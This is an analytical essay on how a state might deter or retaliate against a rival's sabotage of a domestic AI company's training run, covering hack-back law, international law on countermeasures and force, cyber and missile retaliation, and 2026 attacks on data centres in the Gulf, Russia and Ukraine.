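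This might work for stolen cryptocurrency, which a licence holder can seize and return. It is poorly suited to sabotage, because a licence holder would have nothing to recover. Belmark's tampering destroyed 200 million dollars' worth of work without moving any money. Congress also could not make foreign courts respect the immunity. That could be a serious problem if the targets include states, and the press release *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026) lists "foreign adversaries" among them.

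The executive branch has gone further than Congress. In March, the White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promised incentives for companies to "identify and disrupt adversary networks", but did not authorise them to attack anyone. That month an adviser to the National Cyber Director told a conference, "We're not interested in fighting pirates with pirates", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House authorizes private companies to launch 'hack-back' cyberattacks*.

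President Trump reversed this position on 12 August, when he signed the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). The memorandum sets up a programme in which vetted American companies can spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt or destroy their systems. Officials from the Justice and Homeland Security departments must approve each operation in writing, but can't approve one likely to kill or seriously injure someone or to amount to a use of force. The departments may also require a company to put up at least a million dollars, which it loses if it breaks its contract.

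Tarn could benefit from the programme without joining it. A victim can sign a commercial agreement with a participating company and share what it knows about the attackers, and the company can then propose an operation to the government. However, the programme couldn't lawfully target Belmark's own operatives, because it excludes any group that is part of a foreign government or operates wholly under a foreign government's direction.

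Hackers with looser links to a state are a harder case. Under the memorandum, officials are to assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, and a gang that only sometimes works for Belmark would still be a permitted target. This is more permissive than CSIS's reading, which is that the memorandum forbids action against any state-associated group. CSIS warns that working out a group's links to a state could take months, by which time the chance to act may have passed. If officials save time by relying on the assumption of independence, they may mistakenly send a private company to attack a foreign intelligence service.

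Some former officials are worried about the programme as a whole. One told Dustin Volz of the New York Times that companies could take actions beyond the authority of the government's own security agencies (*Trump gives green light to US companies to aim hacks at cybercriminals*).

### What the company and the state need from each other

Tarn, the sabotaged company, has the logs, the snapshots and the engineers who know how the training run should have gone, but only Arvania's government has the authority to retaliate. The company and the government depend on each other but may want different things.

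Tarn wants to resume training and reassure its investors, and it may have staff or customers in Belmark. But Arvania's intelligence service might prefer to watch the intruders for a few weeks without stopping them, while Tarn wastes $20 million of computing a week. The government might want to publish evidence that Tarn considers secret, or to keep the incident secret because it is negotiating with Belmark about something else. If Arvania does retaliate, Belmark may attack Tarn again, since a company is an easier target than a government.

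Tarn may therefore prefer to call the tampering a software bug and not report it, and Arvania can't punish an attack it doesn't know about. An agreement made in advance could reduce this temptation by specifying who may see the logs, how long the government may ask Tarn to leave intruders in place, and who pays for the delay. The decision to retaliate should stay with the government, because it has to deal with Belmark's reaction.

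A firm promise of state protection could also lead Tarn to spend less on its own security. In the earlier example, Tarn faced a 5% chance each year of losing 200 million dollars, so security measures that would remove this risk were worth 10 million a year to it. If they cost 6 million a year, Tarn buys them. But if Arvania promises to refund three-quarters of any loss, the measures are worth only 2.5 million a year to Tarn, and it stops paying for them.

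A promise to retaliate can have the same effect, even though it doesn't cover Tarn's losses. If Tarn believes that Arvania's threat has cut the risk from 5% to 2%, protection is worth 4 million, which is still less than it costs. Once Tarn drops its defences, an attack by Belmark is more likely to succeed, and Arvania's threat may no longer be enough to deter Belmark.

Arvania could make its promise conditional on good security, as an insurer would. But Belmark and Tarn might doubt that a government would ignore the sabotage of its leading AI company just because the company had failed an audit. A fine or the loss of government contracts would be a more believable penalty.

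### Retorsion and countermeasures

International law governs Arvania's response to Belmark. No general treaty covers cyber operations between states, so lawyers mostly apply older rules. The best-known guide to applying them is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. It isn't binding, and the experts recorded many disagreements.

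Arvania's mildest option is retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation. Arvania could expel diplomats, refuse visas or end voluntary aid. These acts would be lawful even if Belmark had done nothing wrong, so Arvania has no legal need to prove its case. Many economic sanctions are also retorsion, but not those that break a trade treaty.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, but that international law permits as an answer to another state's wrong. For example, Arvania might withhold a payment that it owes Belmark under a treaty, or disrupt a Belmark government network. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001:

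- Belmark must have broken an obligation that it owed to Arvania.
- Arvania must be trying to make Belmark stop or repair the damage. It may not act simply to punish.
- Arvania must first demand that Belmark comply. It must also give notice and offer to negotiate, unless it has to act urgently to protect its rights.
- The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, and Arvania should be able to reverse it as far as possible.
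- It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- Arvania must end it once Belmark has met its obligations.

Arvania also breaks the law if it takes a countermeasure against Belmark and Belmark turns out to be innocent, however reasonable the mistake. Arvania was earlier prepared to retaliate when it was 86% sure of Belmark's guilt, and a countermeasure taken on that evidence would have a 14% chance of being illegal. Retorsion avoids this risk because it is lawful even if Belmark is innocent.

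Only states can take countermeasures, so Tarn couldn't justify hacking back by calling it a countermeasure. If Arvania hired a company to carry out an operation, Arvania would be responsible for what the company did.

The rule on proportionality makes countermeasures a weak deterrent. Belmark put its chance of being punished at 21%, so deterring it required a punishment nearly five times as large as the gain it hoped for. A countermeasure has to be proportionate to the injury in the case at hand, so Arvania can't make one harsher to account for attacks it never traced. Retorsion has no such limit, so the harshest lawful response to a modest attack may well be economic.

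### Force and self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. A state may use force if the Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence under Article 51 if an armed attack occurs. Because the prohibition includes threats, Arvania may threaten force only where using it would be lawful, so a public promise to answer any intrusion with missiles would itself break the Charter.

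The *Tallinn Manual* treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. For doubtful cases, it lists eight factors that states are likely to consider, including how severe and immediate the effects are, how directly the operation caused them, and whether it had a military character.

The phrase "scale and effects" comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The court treated only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks. A state that suffers a lesser but still unlawful use of force therefore may not use force in return, and has to rely on retorsion and countermeasures.

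Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Its purpose is to stop an attack or prevent the next one, and a strike only to avenge an attack that has ended is an unlawful reprisal. A cyber operation may be over before anyone knows who did it, so Arvania would need good reason to expect another. Finding Belmark's operatives inside a second data centre might be enough. Arvania would have to report its action to the Security Council. It would also have to choose its targets under the law of armed conflict, which has separate rules on when a data centre is a lawful military target.

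### When a group's acts count as the state's

A state is responsible for what its own army and intelligence services do, even if they exceed their orders. It is also responsible for a private group's act if the group was following the state's instructions or was under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the act as its own.

The International Court of Justice interprets "control" strictly. The United States had financed, armed and trained the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because it was not satisfied that the United States had "effective control" of the operations involved. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups. The International Court of Justice kept to its own test in 2007.

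If Belmark only paid and sheltered a gang that corrupted Tarn's data, the sabotage might not legally be Belmark's act. Arvania could still accuse Belmark of allowing harmful operations from its territory, although states disagree about whether international law requires them to prevent such operations. But if Belmark ordered the sabotage, it would be responsible for that operation even if the gang normally acted independently.

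Such a gang would still be a permitted target under the American memorandum, because Belmark doesn't wholly operate it. An American company under federal supervision could therefore attack the gang as criminals for something that was legally an act of Belmark's government. The United States would also be responsible for the company's operation, so action against criminals could become a dispute between two states.

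### Stolen, corrupted and burnt out

The table assumes that Belmark's intelligence service carried out each attack itself, and that Arvania can prove it.

| Attack | Did Belmark break international law? | Was it a use of force? | Strongest lawful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stolen | Disputed | No | Retorsion, or countermeasures if the intrusion was unlawful |
| Weights silently corrupted | Probably, but the experts disagreed about similar cases | Probably not, unless people are hurt or property is damaged | Countermeasures |
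| Data centre burnt out | Yes | Very probably | Self-defence, if the damage is grave and another attack is likely |

International law doesn't prohibit spying in itself, though the way a state does it may be unlawful. The *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed that cyber theft isn't an armed attack. The theft of a frontier model's weights could shift the balance of power more than a fire at a data centre would, but that kind of harm counts for little under the scale-and-effects test. Arvania minds such a theft more than any other attack, yet its only safe response could be retorsion.

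Silent corruption is one of the cases the manual leaves unsettled. A state generally violates another's sovereignty if it causes physical damage on the other's territory, and the experts thought it could also do so by making equipment there stop working. They couldn't agree on whether an operation that only alters data or makes software behave differently is a violation. Tarn's case falls within that disagreement, because its chips worked perfectly throughout the ten weeks. If the attack was unlawful, Arvania could demand 200 million dollars in compensation and take countermeasures until Belmark paid.

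The case would be stronger if anyone had been using the model. Interfering with a state's own functions, such as tax collection or defence, can violate its sovereignty even without damage. If patients died because a hospital relied on corrupted software, their deaths would count among the effects of the operation, provided Belmark could have foreseen them.

Stuxnet, which destroyed equipment but killed nobody, is the closest precedent for a burnt-out data centre. The *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed that it was a use of force, but only some considered it an armed attack. They agreed that significant destruction of property can amount to an armed attack, so a fire that wrecked a data centre worth billions of dollars would probably qualify. An operation that only switched the data centre off for a few days probably would not, even if it cost Tarn more money than the tampering did.

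### Where states disagree

Governments disagree about when a cyber operation violates sovereignty, and the differences could change what Arvania may do. France said in 2019 that merely penetrating French computer systems may violate its sovereignty. The African Union took a similarly strict view of unauthorised access in 2024. Germany treats sovereignty as a binding rule but excludes operations with negligible effects. The United Kingdom has argued since 2018 that sovereignty is not a separate rule in cyberspace. It considers an operation below the level of force unlawful if it amounts to coercive intervention in another state's affairs, a standard that stealing weights would probably not meet.

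If Arvania agreed with France, it could take countermeasures against the theft, but it would have to accept that its own spies were breaking the law in Belmark's networks. If it agreed with the United Kingdom, its spies would have more freedom, but its AI companies would have less legal protection. A government with capable hackers and valuable AI companies has reasons to want both freedom for its spies and legal protection for its companies.

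States also disagree about what counts as force and when it permits self-defence. The United States sees no gap between a use of force and an armed attack, so it claims the right to defend itself against any unlawful use of force. In a 2020 speech, Israel's deputy attorney general tied the use of force to physical damage, injury or death. The Netherlands has said that very serious financial or economic damage might qualify as a use of force, and France has said that considerable economic damage could make a cyberattack an armed attack. On the Dutch or French view, silent corruption might conceivably justify a much stronger response if it crippled an economy that depended on the model. Tarn's loss of 200 million dollars would be far too small to justify one.

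Allies may not be free to help either. Estonia argued in 2019 that a state may take countermeasures on behalf of another that has been attacked, but France rejected this the same year. The disagreement matters to AI companies that build abroad. If Belmark burnt out an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the Emirates would be the state whose territory had been attacked. The United States could join in the Emirates' self-defence only if asked, and whether it could take countermeasures would depend partly on whether it agreed with Estonia or France. An American company might want to know how the Emirates would respond before putting its largest training run there.

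## Retaliating with a cyber operation

Suppose Arvania decides to retaliate by disrupting one of Belmark's data centres through the network. It can do this without sending soldiers across a border, and it can deny responsibility. But it can't improvise such an operation in the week after it identifies the culprit. Most of the work has to happen months or years earlier, when Belmark may not have done anything yet.

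### What Arvania would have to prepare

Arvania needs a way into the data centre's systems. General Rob Magowan, who heads Britain's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, says in Anews' *UK confirms offensive cyber operations targeting Russia, China, Iran, North Korea* (2026) that British operators get into an adversary's network to learn how it is built, and can then cause an effect inside it. At a well-guarded site, learning the network could take longer than a training run. If Belmark discovers the intruders during that time, it will probably assume that Arvania is planning an attack.

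Arvania can also lose its access over time. Belmark constantly replaces machines and updates software, and may lock Arvania out without ever knowing it was there. If Arvania has a 5% chance of losing its access each month, it has about a 54% chance of still having it after a year.

Once inside, Arvania needs a weakness that lets it do damage, because reading the engineers' email doesn't stop the chips. In June 2025 US Cyber Command helped prevent Iran from firing surface-to-air missiles at American aircraft. A source in an American press report, relayed by Mail.ru's *TR*, said the military had found one weak spot from which it could disrupt the whole system. Another American source warned that such operations are extremely difficult against the main adversaries, because the attacker has to find a critical weakness.

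Arvania must also understand the target well enough to predict what will break, and be able to confine the damage to it. The makers of Stuxnet managed both fairly well. They knew the equipment at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in such detail that the worm wrecked centrifuges there but did little harm to the many other computers it infected. But Russia's NotPetya attack on Ukraine in 2017 spread to companies elsewhere, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug company Merck, and the White House put the total damage at more than 10 billion dollars. Containment would matter a lot to Arvania because AI developers in different countries use much of the same open-source software, so a program that spread out of Belmark's data centre could end up in Tarn's.

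Suppose there is a 70% chance that Arvania still has access, an 80% chance that the weakness can still be exploited, and a 70% chance that Arvania understands the site well enough. If these are independent, the operation has about a 39% chance of working. Preparing operations against three separate sites would raise the chance that at least one works to about 78%, but it would also give Belmark three chances to catch the intruders.

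### A threat that disappears when shown

According to Al Jazeera's *سلاح أمريكا السري الذي عطل دفاعات إيران* (2026), a single photograph of a nuclear warhead can deter an enemy, but a similar photograph of a cyber weapon makes the weapon unusable.

In the original example of the deterrence formula, Belmark expected a punishment of 8.4, but that assumed retaliation would work. If Belmark thinks a cyber operation has a 39% chance of working, the expected punishment falls to about 3.3. Arvania could remove the doubt by proving that it has access to the data centre, but Belmark would then fix the vulnerability. If the fix left Arvania with a 10% chance of success, the expected punishment would be only 0.84, so the proof would have weakened the threat.

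Arvania might do better to make its general skill known and hide the method, and past operations already show some of that skill. But Jason Healey, a former White House director of cyber policy, is sceptical that this deters attacks. He told Newsweek for *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open* (2026) that few could doubt American prowess after the sabotage of Iran's enrichment programme and Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying. In his view, attacks did not fall, and rival states hurried to match the United States.

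Healey can't know how many attacks there would have been otherwise, but his point fits the formula. A reputation for skill persuades Belmark that Arvania could hurt it, though Belmark may mainly doubt that Arvania would retaliate on behalf of a private company.

According to an Al Jazeera article, the United States broke with the usual secrecy in early 2026, when it publicised its offensive capabilities in the weeks before it attacked Iran. Publicity may suit a government that is about to fight, because the opponent has little time to fix its weaknesses, but Arvania wants a threat that lasts for years.

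Carrying out the threat also uses up the capability, as Libicki warned, though how quickly depends on the victim. An Iranian hacking unit called Shahid Kaveh has repeatedly attacked industrial equipment. It broke into Israeli-made control devices in several American states in 2023 and 2024, according to The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026). CERT-FR, the French government's cybersecurity centre, says in *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026) that the unit claimed another campaign in the spring of 2026, which included Israeli refrigeration equipment, and that in October the unit tampered with refrigeration controllers at about 700 French retail sites. Similar attacks hit supermarkets in at least ten other European countries in early November, after weeks of publicity, although it isn't clear that the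 same hackers were responsible.

Cyber capabilities tend to last longest against targets that are hardly worth threatening, and an AI project is close to the other extreme. A small butcher's shop may leave the same insecure controller running for years, but the operator of a data centre worth billions would replace it within days.

Even the state that carries out an operation may not know what it achieved. Stuxnet put roughly 1,000 centrifuges out of action, and American officials estimated that this delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Other analysts thought the delay was much smaller, because Iran replaced the machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Arvania would have the same difficulty if it corrupted ten weeks of a Belmark training run. The loss might be one week or six months, depending on which snapshots Belmark had kept.

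### Disabling, evening the score and sending a message

Magowan has said that Britain's adversaries can't always see the results of its operations, according to Главком's *Велика Британія підтвердила кібератаки проти Росії та Китаю*. Whether this is an advantage depends on the operation's purpose.

If Arvania wants to disable the attackers' tools, secrecy helps. Arvania might wipe the servers that Belmark's operatives use to reach Tarn. Ideally, the operatives would blame faulty equipment, as Tarn's engineers blamed their own code, and lose weeks before starting to rebuild. But the relief is usually temporary. When Iran's internet was failing during the 2026 war, state-aligned hackers switched to other connections, including the Starlink satellite network, according to an analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Iran's Digital War Machine Targeting U.S. Infrastructure*.

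Arvania might instead want Belmark to suffer a loss equal to Tarn's. If Arvania secretly slows Belmark's training by ten weeks, the two projects are level again, even if Belmark never notices. But deterrence will weaken if Belmark notices nothing, because it will conclude that it got away with sabotage and lower its estimate of r, the chance that Arvania retaliates. It may well then attack Tarn again.

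Retaliation works as a signal only if Belmark's leaders realise that the outage was deliberate, that Arvania caused it, and that it was in retaliation for Tarn. They could not learn any of this from an unexplained failure in a data centre. Arvania could explain itself afterwards in a private message, which would let both governments stay quiet in public. But then Dorland, which may be considering an attack of its own, would not hear about the punishment or learn from it.

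According to Lonergan (2022), Fischerkeller is more hopeful about communicating through operations because he sees continuous contest as a form of tacit bargaining. This seems plausible for operations that both sides can see and interpret, but less plausible for sabotage that the victim mistakes for a bug.

These aims conflict because sending a message to Belmark's leaders reveals the access that Arvania would need to disable their tools next time. It may also end years of useful spying through the same access.

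### An eye for an eye

Retaliation in kind would mean spoiling one of Belmark's training runs because Belmark spoiled one of Tarn's. Belmark could hardly miss the connection, and a response of the same type and size is easier to defend as a proportionate countermeasure. It would also damage something Belmark evidently values.

Like any proportionate countermeasure, an equal response is a weak deterrent because Belmark sees only a 21% chance of punishment. Assuming that harm is proportional to delay, Arvania would have to threaten a delay of about 48 weeks to deter Belmark from causing a ten-week delay. If Belmark also thought the retaliatory operation had only a 39% chance of working, Arvania would have to threaten more than 120 weeks, which would be too long to count as retaliation in kind.

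If Dorland has no serious AI project of its own, Arvania can't retaliate in kind. Dorland may rent chips in a third country, but attacking those would hurt a bystander. Arvania would have to choose something else that Dorland cares about, such as its banks or its hacking units, and there is no obvious way to weigh ten weeks of lost training against a day without online banking. Dorland might also see the attack as the start of a new dispute rather than as retaliation.

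Belmark might also publish the weights of its models for anyone to download, as some developers, many of them Chinese, already do. Deleting the developer's copy would then achieve nothing, because the developer could get the weights back from anyone who had downloaded them. Corrupting the public copies would do more harm than good, because it would hurt users in Arvania too, and anyone with an older copy could show that somebody had changed the file.

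Openness protects only the models Belmark has already released. Its next training run is still secret and depends on chips and electricity. A developer that gives away its finished models arguably depends more on the next one for its advantage, so Arvania would target that training run.

The hardest problem is that a data centre may serve hospitals and banks as well as an AI developer. In March 2026 hackers wiped nearly 80,000 computers at Stryker, an American medical technology company, according to The Cipher Brief. Emergency responders across Maryland, who had nothing to do with the war the hackers said they were responding to, lost the system that sends patients' heart readings to hospitals. Arvania could unintentionally cause the same kind of harm by cutting the power to a shared data centre.

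In principle, a cyber operation can be more selective than a missile. Arvania could spoil the training run and leave the hospital's records alone if they are on separate machines and Arvania knows which are which. It can't be selective if it attacks the cooling that both depend on. So the operations that are safest for civilians need the most detailed knowledge of the target and are the hardest to prepare.

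France faced a simple version of this problem after the supermarket attack. Retaliating in kind would have meant spoiling ordinary Iranians' food. According to Boursorama's *La France fourbit sa riposte contre l'Iran après la cyberattaque* (2026), foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot promised only measures that France itself judged proportionate. Such measures don't have to resemble the original attack.

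### Iran's attacks after Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm was preventive sabotage. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. In the three years after the worm was discovered in 2010, attackers whom American officials linked to Iran flooded the websites of major American banks with traffic, making online banking difficult for millions of customers. In August 2012 other attackers wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Oil production continued, but the company spent weeks rebuilding its network.

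People often describe both attacks as Iran's revenge for Stuxnet. The best public evidence of this motive for the bank attacks is an April 2013 memo from the US National Security Agency, which The Intercept published in 2015. Its analysts wrote that intercepted communications indicated the attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector, and that senior Iranian officials knew about them. In 2016 the US Justice Department charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks.

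The Aramco case is weaker. The analysts noted that Iran had suffered a similar attack on its own oil industry in April 2012, four months earlier. That makes the Aramco attack look more like a response to the oil attack than to Stuxnet, and about as close to retaliation in kind as any case on record. The group that claimed responsibility gave a different reason, Saudi policy in countries such as Syria and Bahrain. The bank attackers also gave their own reason, an anti-Islamic film on YouTube. Western governments had imposed harsh financial sanctions on Iran in the same period, so Iranian officials had several possible motives.

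There is no sign that Iran's retaliation made the United States or Israel give up sabotage. The bank attacks died down in 2013, around the time Iran elected a new president and serious nuclear talks began, so we can't confidently attribute much of the decline to American defences or threats.

Stuxnet's effect on Iran's cyber abilities may have outlasted the damage to its centrifuges. Sanam Vakil of the think tank Chatham House told The Irish Times that Iran had learned from the cyberattacks it suffered, most notably Stuxnet. A state that sabotages a rival's training run should expect the rival to study how it was done.

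### The American operation of 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off air strikes at the last moment, and Cyber Command attacked Iranian computers instead. According to press reports, it targeted systems the Revolutionary Guards used to control missile launches and a database they used to plan attacks on oil tankers. Al Jazeera notes that officials leaked the operation but never formally confirmed it. An Iranian minister said that no American cyberattack had succeeded.

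In August of that year, American officials told the New York Times that the operation had wiped out the database and reduced Iran's ability to attack tankers covertly, at least for a while. They had a motive to say so, because colleagues in the administration were asking whether the results justified losing access to an important network and the intelligence it provided. Even a successful cyber operation can cause such a loss.

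Evidence that the cyber operation changed Iran's choices is much harder to find. The same officials said that Iranian cyber operations against American targets continued at a steady rate. In July the Revolutionary Guards openly seized a British-flagged tanker. In September drones and missiles hit Saudi Aramco's largest processing plant. The United States blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. Iran might have done more without the cyber operation, but nobody can show that. The operation probably disabled some tools. If it was also meant as a signal, Iran either didn't recognise it or wasn't deterred by it.

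### Retaliation in 2025 and 2026

Two well-documented American cyber operations from this period supported military operations and were not retaliation. The one against Iran's air defences in June 2025 supported a bombing raid, and Cyber Command's role stayed secret for eight months. In January 2026, Cyber Command cut off electricity and disabled radars in Caracas while American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Both show that cyber operations can work well when the attacker has a long time to prepare and chooses the date, but the date of Arvania's response would depend on Belmark. According to Mail.ru, Erica Lonergan, a scholar of cyber conflict, warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from Iran and Venezuela about a confrontation with China.

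The clearest case of retaliation is the cyberattack on Stryker, which was a response to a missile strike. A group called Handala claimed it as revenge for an American strike on a school in Minab that killed more than a hundred children, according to NDTV's *Iran Avenges Minab School Massacre With Devastating Data Wipe Attack On US*. Handala said it had wiped more than 200,000 devices, well over twice The Cipher Brief's figure. The disruption hurt Stryker's quarterly earnings. On the same day, Handala claimed an attack on the payments company Verifone as a response to air strikes on banking infrastructure, which was at least an attempt to match the target to the grievance.

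Handala sought publicity for the attack and got it. *Handala’s digital storm topples US-Israeli cyber supremacy*, an article in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, presents the attack as proof that Americans are no longer safe at home. The US Justice Department then seized four web domains that it said Iran's intelligence ministry had used, according to Okaz's *واشنطن تفكك شبكة سيبرانية إيرانية استهدفت صحفيين ومعارضين*. The Cipher Brief links Handala to the Revolutionary Guards in one paragraph and to the intelligence ministry in another. This inconsistency would matter to anyone planning to disable the group's tools, because the two organisations have separate hackers.

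Nothing suggests that the attack on Stryker changed American or Israeli policy. A preliminary peace deal followed in June, but the war put far more pressure on both sides than damage to one company could. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say* that American officials did not expect the deal to stop the hackers.

In November, Magowan confirmed that Britain was conducting offensive cyber operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, and said those countries needed to understand that their own operations would have consequences. He didn't name any British operation or the attack it responded to, so his statement is evidence of a policy, but outsiders can't check the policy's results.

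France could become the best test so far, because its government has publicly blamed another state for sabotage of civilian equipment and threatened to respond. The October attack destroyed food worth tens of millions of euros and started fires in at least 15 places. France took four weeks to blame Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Iran denies involvement. Barrot then said that France would seek European sanctions and might take other measures "that we will not discuss publicly" (Irish, 2026, *France summons Iran envoy over supermarket fridge hack, warns of response*). IBTimes UK's *France Warns Iran of Possible Undisclosed Response After Supermarket Cyberattack* cautions that this doesn't establish that France has launched a covert operation.

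The wave of attacks on other European supermarkets came before Barrot's warning, so it doesn't show that the warning failed. If the attacks now stop, outsiders won't know whether Iran stopped because it feared a secret French operation, had suffered one, or had made its point.

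## Retaliating with physical force

Arvania could also retaliate for the sabotage of Tarn by striking one of Belmark's data centres with missiles or drones. It wouldn't have to spend months inside the site's network first, because the building's location is known and fixed. But a strike may kill people, and Belmark would probably treat it as the start of a war. No government appears to have bombed anything in retaliation for the sabotage of an AI system. Iran, Russia and Ukraine all struck data centres in 2026, though, which gives some evidence of what such strikes can do.

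### What a strike adds

If a missile hit one of Belmark's data centres, its leaders would know within minutes that they had been attacked, whereas after cyber-sabotage engineers could spend ten weeks blaming their own code. They could usually identify the attacker from the missile's path or wreckage. Arvania could announce the same day that it was retaliating for the sabotage of Tarn, and Dorland would hear this too.

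The damage also tends to last longer, because Belmark has to buy replacements for burnt chips. A commentary on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua argues that destroying servers can do more than a cyberattack because sanctions force Russia to buy advanced chips through third countries, slowly and at several times the price. The argument is weaker for a country that makes its own chips.

A missile, unlike a cyber weapon, still works after Arvania has revealed it, because Belmark's data centre remains a large building within range. Belmark could surround the site with air defences, which would stop some missiles but perhaps not all.

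The main drawback of physical retaliation is the danger to people. Data centres employ few staff for their size, but many are in populated areas, and drones that air defences shoot down can fall on people nearby. A Russian regional governor said that Ukraine's attacks in October 2026 injured nine people. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) notes that hardly anyone has studied the pollution that reaches nearby residents when a data centre burns.

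A missile strike is also plainly a use of force, and the corruption of Tarn's training data probably wasn't serious enough to justify one legally. Even a government that cared little about the law would hesitate to risk a war over $200 million worth of computing. Belmark knows this, so it will estimate that r, the chance that Arvania retaliates, is low.

The deterrence formula shows how much that matters. Belmark originally put the chance that Arvania would recognise the attack, trace it and retaliate at 21%. If the retaliation is a cyber operation with a 39% chance of working, it has to threaten a loss of more than 122 to deter an attack worth 10. A missile strike with a 90% chance of working would have to threaten a loss of more than 265 if Belmark thinks there is only a 10% chance that Arvania would dare to launch one. The missile is much more likely to work, but it deters less unless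 Belmark would lose more than twice as much from it as from the cyber operation.

Belmark might well fear a strike that much, because it could lead to a war far more damaging than the loss of one data centre. But the war would also be terrible for Arvania, which is why Belmark doubts that Arvania would strike. The threat would be more believable if Belmark had burnt down one of Arvania's data centres and killed the night shift, and it is least believable as a response to quiet tampering.

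### Israel's strike on Hamas hackers

The best-known use of physical force in response to hacking is Israel's bombing of a building in Gaza on 5 May 2019. The Israeli military said that hackers working for Hamas, the group that governed Gaza, used the building, and it announced the strike online with the words "HamasCyberHQ.exe has been removed". The strike is often described as the first time a state responded immediately to a cyberattack with bombs.

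It is much less clear what the hackers had done. The military said they had tried to attack Israeli targets through the network and wanted to disrupt civilians' daily lives, but it did not say what the targets were or how the attack worked. It also said it had blocked the attempt before bombing the building. There was therefore no reported damage to punish and no attack in progress to stop, though the strike may have prevented a later attack.

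Israel and Hamas were also already fighting. Militants in Gaza fired nearly 700 rockets that weekend, and Israel hit more than 300 targets, including the hackers' building. Israel therefore didn't face the decision Arvania would, which is whether hacking alone justifies the use of force. Nor did the United States when it killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who worked for Islamic State, in a drone strike in Syria in August 2015. Hussain had helped to publish the personal details of American military staff, but the United States was at war with Islamic State and also considered him a dangerous recruiter.

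Israel's 2019 strike didn't end the hacking for long. A military spokesman said the strike had left Hamas with no working cyber capability, but in February 2020 the military announced it had foiled another Hamas operation, which used fake profiles of young women to infect soldiers' phones. Hackers who survive a strike can start again with a few laptops, but a strike on an AI project could set it back much further because it depends on thousands of scarce chips in one place.

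### The Gulf, March 2026

On 1 March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

In September Amazon concluded that it could not recover data stored only at two of the sites. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. An AI developer that kept its weights at a single site could lose them permanently.

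Iran also threatened the Stargate campus in the Emirates, originally planned as a ten-square-mile site. The project is now reportedly under review. If Iran's attacks prompted the review, they have affected a frontier-scale AI project without hitting it, by making the region look like a bad place to build. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. Amazon can replace its damaged equipment, but as the Council on Foreign Relations points out, it can't reasonably promise customers that its equipment won't be damaged again.

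### Russia and Ukraine, autumn 2026

Ukrainian government data centres were among the first targets of Russia's cruise missiles in 2022, according to a Microsoft report that CEOBS cites. In September 2026 Russia began hitting commercial ones too. The Russian technology site CNews lists strikes that month on the data centres of at least five companies, including the mobile operator Vodafone. Some of the sites had to suspend operations, and one attack cut off the internet for 100,000 households, according to Daily Sabah.

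Ukraine responded on 8 October by striking a data centre at Sasovo that belongs to Yandex, a company often called Russia's Google. "We always respond in mirror-like fashion," President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that day. Ukrainian drones hit two more Yandex sites within three days and then targeted other companies.

| Date (2026) | Attacker | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Russia | Data centres in Kyiv and elsewhere | Some suspended operations |
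| 8 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo (12 megawatts) | Complete shutdown |
| 9 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga (63 megawatts) | Partial shutdown |
| 11 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir (about 40 megawatts) | Complete shutdown |
| 14 October | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | No effect on operations, according to the bank |
| 18 October | Ukraine | VK, Leningrad region | Services stayed up, according to the company |
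| October | Russia | Five Ukrainian data centres | Known mainly from Russian claims |
| 22 November to 3 December | Russia | Data centres of MKM Telecom and in Dnipro and Vyshhorod | Known mainly from Russian claims |

The power figures come from Tatar-inform's *«Яндекс» не может восстановить почти 3% данных клиентов Cloud после атак БПЛА*. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is also one of the country's main AI developers, and CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) presents the 14 October strike as a blow to Russian AI. But the building was still under construction, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which would explain why the bank noticed so little effect.

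Retaliation wasn't the only reason for Ukraine's choice of targets. On 11 October President Trump announced a truce on attacks against energy facilities. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine paused attacks on oil refineries for 3 days*, Zelenskyy later said that Ukraine had spared Russian oil refineries for 72 hours and attacked other targets instead, including data centres. A government that has promised to spare one kind of target can evidently attack data centres instead.

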